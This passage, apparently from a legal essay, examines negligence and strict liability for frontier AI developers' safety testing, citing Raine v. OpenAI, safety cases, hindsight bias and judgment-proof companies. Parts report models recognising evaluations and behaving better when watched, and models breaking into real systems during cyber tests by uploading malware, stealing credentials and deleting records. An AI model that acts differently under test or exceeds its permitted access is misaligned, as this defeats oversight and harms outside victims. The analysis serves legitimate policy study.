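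When a court takes a hard look at an agency's decision, it concentrates on questions that a judge can answer without scientific training. It asks whether the agency overlooked an important problem, whether it answered serious criticism, whether its conclusion follows from its own evidence, and whether it finished the study before it made the decision. A court could ask the same about an AI assessment. In the hospital case, it might find that the developer never considered attacks on medical equipment, or that its report called the model safe even though it described a successful break-in.

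The Supreme Court made this review more lenient in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin, after preparing an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court set the approval aside, mainly because the board had not sufficiently studied the extra oil drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the Court that judges must defer substantially to an agency's choices about the scope and depth of its study, provided the choices are reasonable and the agency explains them. The board did not have to study separate projects that other people might build. A flaw in the statement does not necessarily invalidate an approval unless there is reason to think that a better statement might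 have changed the agency's decision.

Developers have a weak claim to the same deference. Courts defer to an agency because Congress gave it the decision and because it has no financial stake in the railway, whereas a frontier developer earns money from the release it is assessing. The limit on studying other people's projects also fits developers poorly. A criminal's attack is someone else's project, but statutes on frontier models require developers to assess that kind of misuse.

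The remedies also differ, because an agency that loses usually has to redo the work, while a developer that loses a tort case has to pay for an injury that has already happened. Another problem is that a court that looks only at process can end up favoring long reports over good tests. A developer could discuss every danger at length and answer every critic, yet try each attack only once. Hard-look review is therefore a good way to catch careless paperwork and obvious gaps, but the patient would still need an expert to show that the tests were weak.

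### Raine v. OpenAI

The closest real dispute concerns the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT about killing himself. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that the chatbot encouraged him and gave him practical help, and that OpenAI released the underlying model, GPT-4o, without testing it properly.

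According to the lawsuit, as reported by PPC Land, Altman compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week by moving the release forward to 13 May 2024, a day before a competing launch by Google. The parents also allege that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red-teaming, according to Tech Policy Press. The *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from another family's suit, also alleges that the evaluation was compressed into one week.

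The parents' *First Amended Complaint* supports this account with remarks by insiders. A member of the team that evaluates catastrophic risks reportedly called the process "squeezed" and not the best way to do it. The parents say employees were dismayed that the company treated its new safety protocol as an afterthought. The parents also argue that the rush left OpenAI with contradictory rules, under which the model had to refuse requests for help with self-harm but also had to assume that users had good intentions and not ask them what they meant.

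The parents' most interesting evidence concerns the quality of OpenAI's tests. In August 2025, OpenAI published new results for GPT-4o alongside its next major model. GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time when testers sent a single message, but only 73.5% of the time in conversations with several exchanges. The parents infer that OpenAI had originally tested the model almost entirely with single requests, although it had built the product for long conversations. On the day they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on.

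This is a good example of a test that was too weak, but the two scores are not conclusive. OpenAI chose harder conversations for the newer test, so length may not explain the whole fall. The jury would also have to decide what a careful developer would have done in May 2024. A month before the release, Microsoft researchers had published a way to break chatbots' safeguards over several exchanges, which might help the parents. OpenAI might reply that its improved 2025 tests are not evidence of earlier carelessness, since American courts generally do not let juries treat later safety improvements as proof of negligence.

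Even an excellent assessment at release in May 2024 would have examined a product that OpenAI later changed. Raine used ChatGPT from September 2024, and the parents say that OpenAI loosened its rules on self-harm again in February 2025. The parents may therefore do better to argue that OpenAI should also have tested the changes.

OpenAI maintains that its testing was thorough. Its November 2025 court filing also denies that ChatGPT caused the death and says that the chatbot directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). In OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company says that the parents quoted selected parts of the conversations that need more context, but it does not discuss how it tested GPT-4o. In a public interview on the day Raine died, Altman defended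 the company's approach more generally, arguing that developers learn to build safe systems by releasing them and getting feedback while the stakes are fairly low. This is partly true, since no laboratory can imitate millions of users. But early release puts those users at risk, and a court applying the Hand formula would have to take that risk into account.

No court has yet decided whether OpenAI's testing was adequate. A San Francisco judge combined the case with a dozen similar ones early in 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By December the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described the families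 as still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. One of the main disputes is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a service, as OpenAI argues, the families could not use the stricter rules for defective products. They would have to prove negligence, so the quality of OpenAI's testing would matter more.

No statute required OpenAI to assess GPT-4o when it released the model. If a statute had specified what kind of evaluation to run and for how long, the parents could prove a violation from calendars and emails. Without such a statute, they can use those records to establish whether the testing took a week, but they will need an expert to testify about whether a week was enough.

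### Finding a neutral expert

An expert to testify about the assessment may be hard to find, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models have ties to the developers. An evaluator who testifies against one developer may worry that no developer will work with them again.

Ties of this kind do not disqualify a witness. The other side can raise them in cross-examination, and jurors can judge for themselves. This works well enough when each side has a competent expert, but it does not help a patient who cannot find one. A federal judge can then appoint a neutral expert. In the 1990s litigation over silicone breast implants, Judge Sam Pointer appointed four scientists to examine whether the implants caused disease across the body. The scientists found no good evidence that the implants did, and their report was very influential because neither side had picked them.

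A judge could ask a similar panel whether a developer's cyberattack tests met the standards of their time. University researchers and staff of government AI institutes would be obvious candidates. They would need access to the model and the original test files, which a court can order the developer to provide. However, judges seldom appoint such panels, and a panel may give the jury the false impression that specialists agree when they don't.

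Ramakrishnan favours independent checks before release. These would also help courts, because the patient could call a witness who had examined the model before the dispute began.

### Models that recognise a test

Even an honest expert may be unable to say what a test result means, because some models can tell that they are being tested and behave better as a result. Their test results may reveal little about how they behave in ordinary use.

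In about 13% of the conversations in one set of automated tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected it was being tested, according to the system card Anthropic published with the model in September 2025. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the internal signals associated with such suspicions, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, which suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on noticing the test.

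The problem had become worse by February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. According to the model's system card, the outside evaluator Apollo Research saw many signs that early versions recognised its tests. Apollo therefore declined to give a formal assessment, as it thought it could learn little about the model's true tendencies without substantial further experiments. Anthropic released the model after running other tests itself.

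Either side could use such a document in court. The developer would argue that it had hired an independent evaluator, reported the difficulty openly and used other methods, and a victim would argue that the developer had released a model its own evaluator had been unable to assess. Neither argument is obviously wrong. A court would probably want to know what the developer did once it understood the problem. It could have built more realistic tests from real conversations, examined the model's internal signals, or limited what the model could do until it had better evidence. A developer that published the good scores without mentioning that the model had recognised the tests would have a much weaker case.

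A model that breaks into a practice network has shown that it can do so, whether or not it detected that the network was fake. A model that fails or refuses might act differently in real use, because it may have detected the test. A result that shows danger is therefore usually better evidence than one that suggests safety, and a developer should not treat the two alike.

### Judging a decision after the disaster

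A jury considers the developer's tests only because something has gone wrong, and by then the danger looks obvious. People who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias.

Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how hindsight affects judgments of negligence in an experiment published in 1995. They gave participants much the same evidence about a city that could pay for a precaution to protect a riverside property from floods. One group acted as officials deciding, before any flood, whether the city should take the precaution. Another acted as jurors deciding, after a flood, whether the city had been negligent not to take it. The precaution seemed necessary to 24% of the officials, but 57% of the jurors found the city negligent. The jurors also estimated a higher probability of flooding.

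A third group also acted as jurors, but was warned about hindsight and told to consider how events might have turned out differently. Their verdicts did not differ significantly from those of the other jurors. The participants were not real jurors who had sat through weeks of evidence, so the exact figures may not apply in a courtroom. But the gap is large, and later research found hindsight bias in judges too.

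In Case A, the short assessment was reasonable if the original probability of an attack was 1%, but negligent if it was 2%. A juror who has just seen photographs of a paralysed hospital could easily double the estimate without noticing. Raising the estimate after an attack is sound reasoning about the actual risk, because if the two figures seemed equally plausible beforehand, the attack makes 2% twice as likely as 1% to be the right one. But the developer had to decide without knowing that an attack would happen, and negligence depends on what a careful developer could have known at the time.

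Courts can reduce hindsight bias by relying on evidence from before the release, such as a written forecast, a testing standard then in force or a competitor's practice. A court-appointed panel could also review several developers' assessments without knowing which model later caused harm. If the panel passed the defendant's assessment, a jury would have good reason to hesitate before calling it careless.

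Hindsight can also help a court, because an accident may reveal an easy and obvious test that nobody had thought to run. Although a harsh jury is unfair to the developer, an injured patient starts at a disadvantage because the developer designed the tests, wrote the report and controlled the model. But developers who expect juries to condemn any honest record in hindsight may prefer to keep no record. That is a separate problem, which concerns their incentive to test at all.

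### Safety cases and outside review

Many of these disputes would be easier if the developer had to explain its reasoning before release. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, propose that it do so in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The nuclear and aviation industries already use them. A safety case has four parts, which in the hospital example might look like this:

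- Objective: the model must not significantly raise the risk of a successful attack on a hospital.
- Argument: the model cannot carry out such an attack even if it tries, and helps skilled attackers very little.
- Evidence: results from hundreds of attempts on realistic practice networks, and a report by outside red-teamers.
- Scope: the argument holds only for this version of the model, with these safeguards and this type of access.

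A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to show otherwise. This is stricter than a checklist of completed tests. For example, a developer that reports running cyberattack tests must also explain why passing them means that hospitals are safe enough. Similarly, a developer that says it followed its own safety framework must justify that framework.

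The statement of scope would help a court deal with models that change after testing. In the example that Buhl and colleagues sketch, the developer allows for a year of expected improvements in how people use the model and a limited amount of further training. Once the model passes either limit, the developer must write a new safety case. A court could then tell from the records whether the old safety case still applied. The example also requires the yearly probability that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths to be below one in ten million. Nobody can currently measure an AI model's risk so precisely, so a developer that adopted such a figure would find it very hard to defend in court.

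Safety cases can fail badly. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that its writers had missed the danger, largely because everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was safe and treated the exercise as paperwork. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics say safety cases give false assurance and that there is little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners consider them effective. They add that methods for frontier AI are still at an early stage, and that nobody yet knows how to make a reliable case for much more dangerous models.

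For this reason, they want an independent reviewer to examine the safety case before the people who decide on the release see it. The Nimrod's safety case also had an independent adviser, so calling a reviewer independent is not enough. A court should ask who chose and paid the reviewer, how long the review lasted, whether the reviewer could run new tests on the final version, and whether the developer could stop the reviewer from publishing criticism. A three-day review of the developer's own summary adds very little.

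A good review would also simplify the patient's case. If the reviewer wrote before the release that the cyberattack tests used too few attempts, and the developer went ahead without doing more, the patient would no longer need an expert to reconstruct the standards of the time. The developer could hardly argue that the problem was clear only in hindsight. If the reviewer had instead repeated the tests and found them sound, the patient would have to explain what both the developer and the reviewer should have noticed.

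## Whether liability discourages developers from looking for danger

If developers avoid testing because victims could use the results against them in court, liability undermines the very assessments it is supposed to encourage.

### The argument for staying ignorant

The argument has four steps:

- Victims who sue can make a developer hand over its test results.
- The results help them prove that the model could cause the harm and that the developer knew it.
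- A developer that knew of a danger and released the model anyway may owe punitive damages as well as compensation.
- A developer that cares only about money will therefore test less.

The first three steps are largely correct. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, including emails and raw test data. Suppose a developer's testers report that its model broke into 12 of 50 practice hospital networks. After a real attack, an injured patient can use the report to show what the model could do and that managers had been warned. If the developer had run no tests, she would have to pay experts to examine the model, and the managers could truthfully testify that nobody had warned them.

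It is less certain that liability discourages developers from testing, because testing also helps them. A developer can fix the dangers it finds, which makes a lawsuit less likely, and a thorough testing programme supports its claim to have taken reasonable care. Ramakrishnan acknowledges this defence but points out that the record of testing also gives the victim's lawyers more to attack.

The law professor Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argued that liability discourages chemical manufacturers from testing their products. People with cancer who sue a manufacturer must produce research showing that its chemical can cause their disease. The manufacturer is best placed to do that research, but if it does none, the victims usually have no case. A manufacturer that tests gets much less reliable protection. Some states excuse a company whose state-of-the-art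 research missed a danger, but others do not, and a company whose research falls slightly short of that standard may lose the protection and have its own bad results used against it.

Margaret Berger, another law professor, identified a similar problem the same year in *Eliminating General Causation* and proposed a more drastic solution. Victims would no longer have to prove that a substance can cause their disease. A company would be liable for failing to develop and share the information needed to judge the risk. The obvious objection is that companies would pay for some illnesses their products did not cause.

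Ramakrishnan thinks the problem may be worse in frontier AI. Carmakers and chemical companies also answer to regulators that can demand tests and disclosure, whereas supervision of AI developers is much weaker. Society also depends heavily on AI developers to discover new risks, such as models that evade human control, because they employ many of the leading experts.

But Wagner's argument concerns diseases that appear decades after exposure and have many possible causes. A cyberattack does its damage within hours or days, and experts can test a stored copy of the model afterwards, so a developer cannot count on its model's abilities remaining unknown. In such cases, a developer that didn't test mainly avoids leaving evidence that it knew of the danger. The comparison with chemicals is closer for slow harms, such as any effect that years of talking to chatbots may have on mental health.

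### Whether makers of toxic products tested less

A 1984 study by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, found no toxicity information at all for about 80% of some 48,500 largely unregulated chemicals. The figure was 38% for pesticides and their ingredients and 25% for drugs and their ingredients, which companies generally had to test before sale. Since victims could sue the makers of all these products, liability alone cannot explain the difference. This suggests that a legal duty to test increases testing, although a company would probably test a pill more carefully than an industrial solvent even without one.

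Wagner also examined 43 relatively little-studied chemicals. The number of patents mentioning a chemical was typically 10 to 1,000 times the number of toxicity studies on it, so companies were investing in new uses. Yet the number of patents had almost no correlation with the number of long-term animal studies (0.09, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The number of court cases correlated very strongly with the number of studies of disease in human populations (0.94).

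Wagner takes the second result as evidence that research attracts lawsuits. This is plausible, but lawsuits also prompt research, and a chemical that harms many people will attract both. Wagner concedes that nobody could prove that liability rules made companies avoid learning about hazards. The companies had other reasons not to test. Testing was expensive, customers assumed that products were safe, and managers could expect to change jobs before a slow disease appeared.

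Individual cases give more direct evidence. Between 1975 and 1980, Johnson & Johnson received 150 of the more serious complaints about its tampons. It checked whether returned tampons met its manufacturing specifications, but a California court found that it had never studied whether tampons were linked to vaginal infection. When a user with toxic shock syndrome sued, the company's experts argued that no study had proved tampons caused the disease.

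A.H. Robins had sold the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, for almost three years when its project coordinator wrote that it was time to collect data on how the device's string held up inside the uterus. A staff scientist later found defects in 268 of 303 used strings. The scientist's boss swore that the company had no written record of the examinations. Neither the delay nor the denial protected Robins, which filed for bankruptcy in 1985 after thousands of women sued. The Kansas Supreme Court upheld punitive damages against the company, partly because it had dropped or concealed studies with unfavourable results.

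In 1994, an appeals court upheld punitive damages against Dow Corning in a breast implant case, partly because the company had concealed unfavourable research. It had held back a study of four dogs for several years and then published it without the bad findings. The court objected to the concealment, and a company that had published the full results promptly would have been in a much better position. Companies could still wrongly conclude that Dow Corning should never have studied the dogs, because the court-appointed panel discussed earlier found no good evidence that implants caused the disease it examined.

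Companies can also shape the evidence instead of avoiding it. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2023), Wagner describes how many companies have delayed or reduced their legal responsibility by controlling research on their products.

There is a lack of evidence that liability makes AI developers test less. Ramakrishnan relies on developers' incentives and the experience of other industries, not on data about how much developers test. Several developers publish test results that embarrass them, so liability has not stopped them from looking for danger. But nobody outside these companies knows which tests they decided not to run.

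### Why strict liability is only a partial cure

A warning in the developer's files matters less under strict liability, but Ramakrishnan argues that it would still matter because juries can award punitive damages, and tend to award more for pain and suffering, when a defendant behaved badly. A legislature could abolish both kinds of award, but compensation for measurable losses alone may be too small to make a developer careful.

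The other reason is that victims under strict liability don't have to prove fault, so they may win just by proving that the model caused their harm. Creating evidence that a model can cause that kind of harm therefore exposes the developer to more liability than it would under a fault-based rule.

All the figures in Case A are invented. The assessment and fixes cost $100 million and reduce the probability of a $20 billion attack from 1% to 0.4%. Suppose the test report describes a danger that the fixes reduced but did not remove. Under negligence, victims win 60% of the time if they can use the report, but only 20% of the time if the developer never tested. Under strict liability for all developers, they win 80% and 50% of the time, respectively. Under either rule, a developer that has such a report and loses also owes $20 billion in punitive damages.

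| Rule | Expected cost of skipping the assessment | Expected cost of doing it, including the $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $40 million | $196 million |
| Strict liability for all developers | $100 million | $228 million |
| Strict liability only for developers that skip | $200 million | $196 million |
| The same, with no punitive damages based on the report | $200 million | $148 million |

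The assessment prevents $120 million of expected harm, but under a negligence rule it leaves the developer $156 million worse off. Under strict liability for all developers, it still leaves the developer $128 million worse off.

### Penalising the missing assessment

Conditional strict liability reverses the incentive. In the third row of the table, skipping the assessment costs $4 million more than doing it, assuming that victims always win against a developer that skipped. If victims lost even one case in 20, skipping would cost $190 million, which is again less than assessing.

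Wagner's remedy is similar. If a manufacturer has not done one or two basic laboratory tests, courts presume that its product caused a victim's serious illness once the victim shows exposure and a plausible link. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, but must then resolve the scientific uncertainty itself, including questions that no experiment can answer. A manufacturer that has run a comprehensive set of tests and found its product safe is immune from suit.

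A manufacturer whose basic tests gave a worrying result falls between the two. It has escaped the presumption, and further tests might give victims the evidence they need. Wagner accepts that it would continue testing mainly because of market pressure, not liability. An AI developer could likewise run one cheap cyberattack test, notice signs of danger and stop. A statute could require more thorough tests whenever a basic one finds such signs, but it would also need quality standards like those discussed earlier.

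Lin (2010) proposed treating a failure to test chemicals as a public nuisance, meaning an interference with a right the whole community shares, so that a court could order the tests without waiting for an injury. For AI, such an order would be more useful than damages if courts could issue it before release, although judges might hesitate to design a testing programme.

### Privilege and vague records

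A developer can do the assessment and still try to keep it out of court. American law protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to obtain legal advice, and largely protects documents prepared for a lawsuit, so a developer might have its lawyers hire the testers and receive the report. But in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the protection covers communications, not the underlying facts. The patient could not read a tester's letter to the lawyers, but she could still question the tester under oath about whether the model had broken into a practice network.

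Companies have used lawyers this way after data breaches. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people in the field for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements and restricted who in the company could see the findings. If AI developers did the same, the engineers who could fix a model might never learn what was wrong with it.

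A statutory duty to assess makes it harder for a developer to keep its assessments secret in a lawsuit. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an investigator's report on a data breach, because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons even without a lawsuit. A court could likewise order a developer to hand over the results of a legally required test, because the developer would have had to run the test anyway. A developer that wants to prove it did the assessment usually has to disclose it, because a party generally cannot rely on a document in court while keeping it secret from the other side.

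Vague records are harder to prevent. A tester can write that "further work may be warranted" but tell managers in person that the model broke into 12 networks. Courts can punish a company for destroying evidence, but usually not for failing to write things down. A statute could specify what the record must contain, such as the number of attempts and successes and the full test logs.

### When the test itself does damage

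Testing can also hurt people outside the company. In September 2026, Anthropic published an account of four incidents in which its models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of computer code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
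- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped once it recognised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

The same outside partner had built all four exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models also lacked their usual protections against cyber misuse, which is standard because these tests are meant to discover what a model can do without such protections. Anthropic believes proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents.

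Anthropic's investigation of incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations shows both why developers should look for danger and why a lawyer might advise against it. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covered the first three cases and was published in July, nine days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. Anthropic initially called the cases closer to operational failures. After further work, it found a fourth case and concluded that its models had been reckless and had tended to misread evidence that their surroundings were real. It also admitted that its tests before release had given no warning of such severe misbehaviour. A victim's lawyer could quote all of this, whereas a developer that had never searched its records would have had nothing to admit. Anthropic published its findings anyway, which counts against the strongest version of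 the argument that liability discourages developers from looking.

Testing a model's ability to hack can cause an accident, so liability for such accidents gives developers another reason to skip the test. But exempting tests from liability would be a mistake, because developers would then have less reason to isolate them. Negligence law suits this problem fairly well, since a developer can reduce its liability by cutting the model off from the internet, limiting how long it runs and watching it closely. Combined with a penalty for skipping the assessment, negligence law gives developers a reason to test safely.

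Legal claims over testing have already begun. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over its models' July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the group wants the court to prohibit unauthorised access, not award damages. OpenAI calls the suit meritless.

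The next day, senators discussed the incidents at a hearing. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push for civil and criminal liability, on the theory that it would give companies more reason to prevent such attacks. Senator Josh Hawley described the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it". But Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that the bill he had announced would make developers liable for reckless design. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, so a developer with no warnings in its files would be harder to sue. The bill could avoid rewarding ignorance by treating a failure to run basic tests as reckless in itself. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, urged the senators to adopt strict liability instead. That would make the developer's knowledge less important, but the problems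 with punitive damages and causation would remain.

### Limited protection for test results

One remedy is to restrict how victims can use test results. Congress took a similar approach to road safety. It required states to identify dangerous stretches of road, and states worried that accident victims would use the lists to sue them. Federal law now keeps information compiled for this purpose out of lawsuits, and the Supreme Court upheld that protection in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003). Victims can still use information that an agency, such as the police, collected for another purpose.

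Copying this rule for AI would go too far, because a developer's test results may be the only good evidence of what it knew. A narrower rule could let victims use the results to prove causation and obtain compensation, but not to obtain punitive damages. In the table's last row, doing the assessment then costs $52 million less than skipping it. The developer should lose this protection if it hid the results or released the model without responding to them, because otherwise the rule would protect the managers who most deserve punitive damages.

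### Mandatory disclosure

If developers had to send full test results to a public authority, they would gain little by hiding them from victims. But a duty to disclose can discourage testing if there is no duty to test. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, companies had to submit any safety information they already had on a new chemical. Wagner notes that a company reporting a danger risked demands for more tests or limits on sales, while a company that knew nothing would probably escape attention. Only about 17% of the submissions included any information on long-term safety. In a 2004 article, Wagner made the same criticism of environmental regulation more broadly. Congress strengthened the Act in 2016, partly by making it easier for regulators to order tests.

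For AI, this suggests that a statute should require specific tests and disclosure of their results, including accidents during testing. In September 2026, senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup Hugging Face*, 2026). Under a disclosure duty, developers would have to provide such information whether or not a senator asked for it. Some details, such as working attack code, would have to stay confidential, but a court could let a victim's experts examine them under a secrecy order.

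### Tests run by outsiders

A developer cannot choose to stay ignorant of dangers if someone else decides which tests to run and keeps the results. At the September hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, the founder of Apollo Research, recommended required evaluations during development and internal use. Senator Richard Blumenthal supported a bill that would have the Department of Energy set up a programme to test advanced models. Ramakrishnan's proposal of extra damages for developers that fail to hire independent investigators would also encourage outside investigation.

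Outsiders must also have the capacity to run the tests. By 1987, the US government had completed animal cancer tests on only 308 of the 594 substances its agencies had nominated. Tests of AI models are much faster, but new models also appear far more often than new cancer studies did. Government testers could limit themselves to the most dangerous abilities and leave routine tests to private evaluators.

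Outside testers can cause accidents too. An outside partner built the exercises in all four of Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took unauthorised actions online. The law should make clear who pays for such damage. Few small evaluators would accept the work if they had to pay for everything a frontier model did during a test, but an evaluator that paid nothing would have less reason to check the internet connection. One solution is to let victims claim in full from the developer, which could then recover part of the money from a careless evaluator.

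## Whether liability deters harm larger than the developer can pay

Liability can deter a developer only if several things are true when it decides whether to assess its model:

- It expects victims to sue if the model harms them.
- It expects them to win.
- It expects to pay for all of their losses.
- It weighs that expense against the cost of the assessment before it releases the model.

These conditions are fairly realistic for an attack on a single hospital, although causation is hard to prove. In a catastrophe, they can all fail. A developer with $40 billion cannot pay for $500 billion of harm. Victims abroad may collect even less. Weil (2024) points out in *The limits of liability* that courts may struggle to enforce a judgment against a developer with few assets in the country where the injuries occurred.

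Some catastrophes would make lawsuits impossible. In the interview with Filan, Weil gave human extinction as the extreme case, but added that a smaller disaster could also leave a country without working courts. Some developers may also ignore the risk of liability because their leaders don't believe the danger is real. Weil accepted that liability alone would do little to deter Meta if Yann LeCun, its leading scientist at the time, did not believe in extinction risk.

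A catastrophe would also hurt the people who run the company, so they have some reason to be careful even without the threat of a lawsuit. Weil replies that they would bear only a tiny share of the harm. A one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world may seem acceptable to a company with a 50% chance of earning $100 billion, although it is a terrible bet for everyone else.

### The judgment-proof problem

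Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people and companies that can cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 who causes an accident loses $30,000, whether the victim's losses are $30,000 or $100,000. The other $70,000 of harm costs that person nothing, so it gives them no reason to be careful.

Shavell's corporate example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant, which could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility may build the plant even when society would be better off with a coal plant, and it may then spend too little on safety.

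Let x be the cost of the company's precautions, p(x) the probability of an accident after it takes them, L the harm and y the company's assets. Society wants the company to minimise x + p(x)L, the cost of precautions plus the expected harm. Under strict liability, a company that cares only about its average financial result minimises x + p(x)y instead, because it cannot lose more than y. In Case B, the developer's assets are 8% of the harm, so preventing a dollar of expected harm saves it only eight cents.

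Negligence gives companies a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does. A company that takes proper care pays nothing for accidents under negligence, but under strict liability it has fewer accidents and still pays for them. Shavell shows that a company whose assets are somewhat smaller than the harm may therefore take proper care under negligence but too little under strict liability. If its assets are small enough, it takes too little care under both rules.

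### Case B

In Case B, the assessment and fixes cost $100 million and reduce the probability of a $500 billion attack from 0.1% to 0.04%, which saves society $300 million on average. The table shows what the developer saves, assuming that victims always win and collect all of the developer's assets.

| | Strict liability for all developers | Strict liability only for developers that skip |
|---|---|---|
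| Expected damages if the developer skips | $40 million | $40 million |
| Expected damages if it complies | $16 million | $0 |
| Saving from complying | $24 million | $40 million |
| Cost of the assessment and fixes | $100 million | $100 million |
| Shortfall | $76 million | $60 million |

Neither rule makes the assessment worthwhile for the developer. It would become worthwhile only if the developer had about $167 billion to lose under strict liability for all developers, or $100 billion if only developers that skip the assessment are liable. Ordering the developer to pay more after an attack would not help, because it would already have lost everything.

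A civil penalty can help because the state can impose it without waiting for an attack. Of 1,000 developers that skip the assessment in Case B, 999 on average will cause no attack and will still have money to pay. If only developers that skip the assessment are liable, an expected civil penalty of at least $60 million would close the gap. If the state detects half of all omissions, the actual penalty has to be at least $120 million. Under strict liability for all developers, these figures are $76 million and $152 million.

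Current American penalties are far too small. California would need to prove 120 violations to collect $120 million at its maximum of $1 million each. New York or Illinois, which can charge up to $3 million for each repeat violation, would need to prove 41. The European Union can charge up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, which reaches $120 million at a turnover of $4 billion. SB 1047's larger penalties would mostly have come after an attack, when a developer in Case B would already be bankrupt.

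A penalty for skipping the assessment does not solve Shavell's other problem, that companies undertake activities they should avoid altogether. Suppose a properly assessed model would earn its developer $150 million but offer no other benefit to society. The remaining expected harm in Case B is $200 million, so the developer should not release the model. But it expects to pay at most $16 million in damages, so it will release the model anyway. To stop it, the law would have to forbid the release or make the developer pay for much more of the risk.

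### Moving the danger into a smaller company

A wealthy company can also reduce how much it could lose in a lawsuit. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied dangers such as workplace chemicals, which may cause disease long after workers are exposed. The eventual damages can be enormous, and the delay gives a company time to avoid paying them. One way is to hand the dangerous work to a small, separate company that will have little money when the victims sue.

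Ringleb and Wiggins statistically analyzed small companies that entered the American economy between 1967 and 1980. They linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in the rate at which small corporations entered risky industries, and concluded that companies might be moving dangerous work into separate companies on a significant scale. However, major new laws on workplace safety and pollution date from the same years, so it is hard to isolate the effect of liability.

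*Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) describes an extreme example of a company that could not pay its penalty. In 1973 Allied Chemical subcontracted its production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. Kepone dust covered the factory floor, and emissions from the plant sometimes stopped traffic nearby. The Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was worth only $32 by then and never paid.

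Alberini and Austin also tested whether strict liability for cleaning up pollution made toxic spills less serious. The number of American states with such a rule rose from 27 in 1987 to 40 in 1995, so they could compare states and years. In their simpler analyses, they found no reduction. Strict liability appeared to make spills less serious only after they accounted for states with worse spills being more likely to adopt it. They also found signs that companies were moving risky work to smaller firms, apparently on a wide scale, so strict liability may have encouraged evasion too.

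The analogy with AI is imperfect because a cyberattack does its damage quickly, which gives a developer less time to move its assets out of reach, and because training a frontier model costs far too much for a company like Life Sciences. But a large developer could train the model and let a thinly funded subsidiary release it. This would protect the developer only if the law held the subsidiary alone responsible, so a statute that also covers training, as the Future of Life Institute's model bill does, would make the arrangement harder to use.

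Shavell suggests extending liability to others who have assets and some control over the company that causes the harm. Courts can sometimes do this already by holding a parent company liable for its subsidiary, which lawyers call "piercing the corporate veil". Ramakrishnan notes that several frontier developers also work closely with the companies that supply their computing power, such as Amazon and Microsoft. In Case B, a partner with another $127 billion at stake would bring the total at stake to $167 billion, enough to make the assessment worthwhile if the two companies acted as one. But if the partner has no say over testing, making it liable may only persuade it to stop supplying the developer.

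A legislature could also require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets or to buy liability insurance. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines both remedies. A minimum asset requirement can exclude companies that should be free to operate. In Case B, a developer with $40 billion can easily afford the $200 million of expected harm that remains after the assessment, but a rule that required $500 billion in assets would shut it out.

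### Negligence near insolvency

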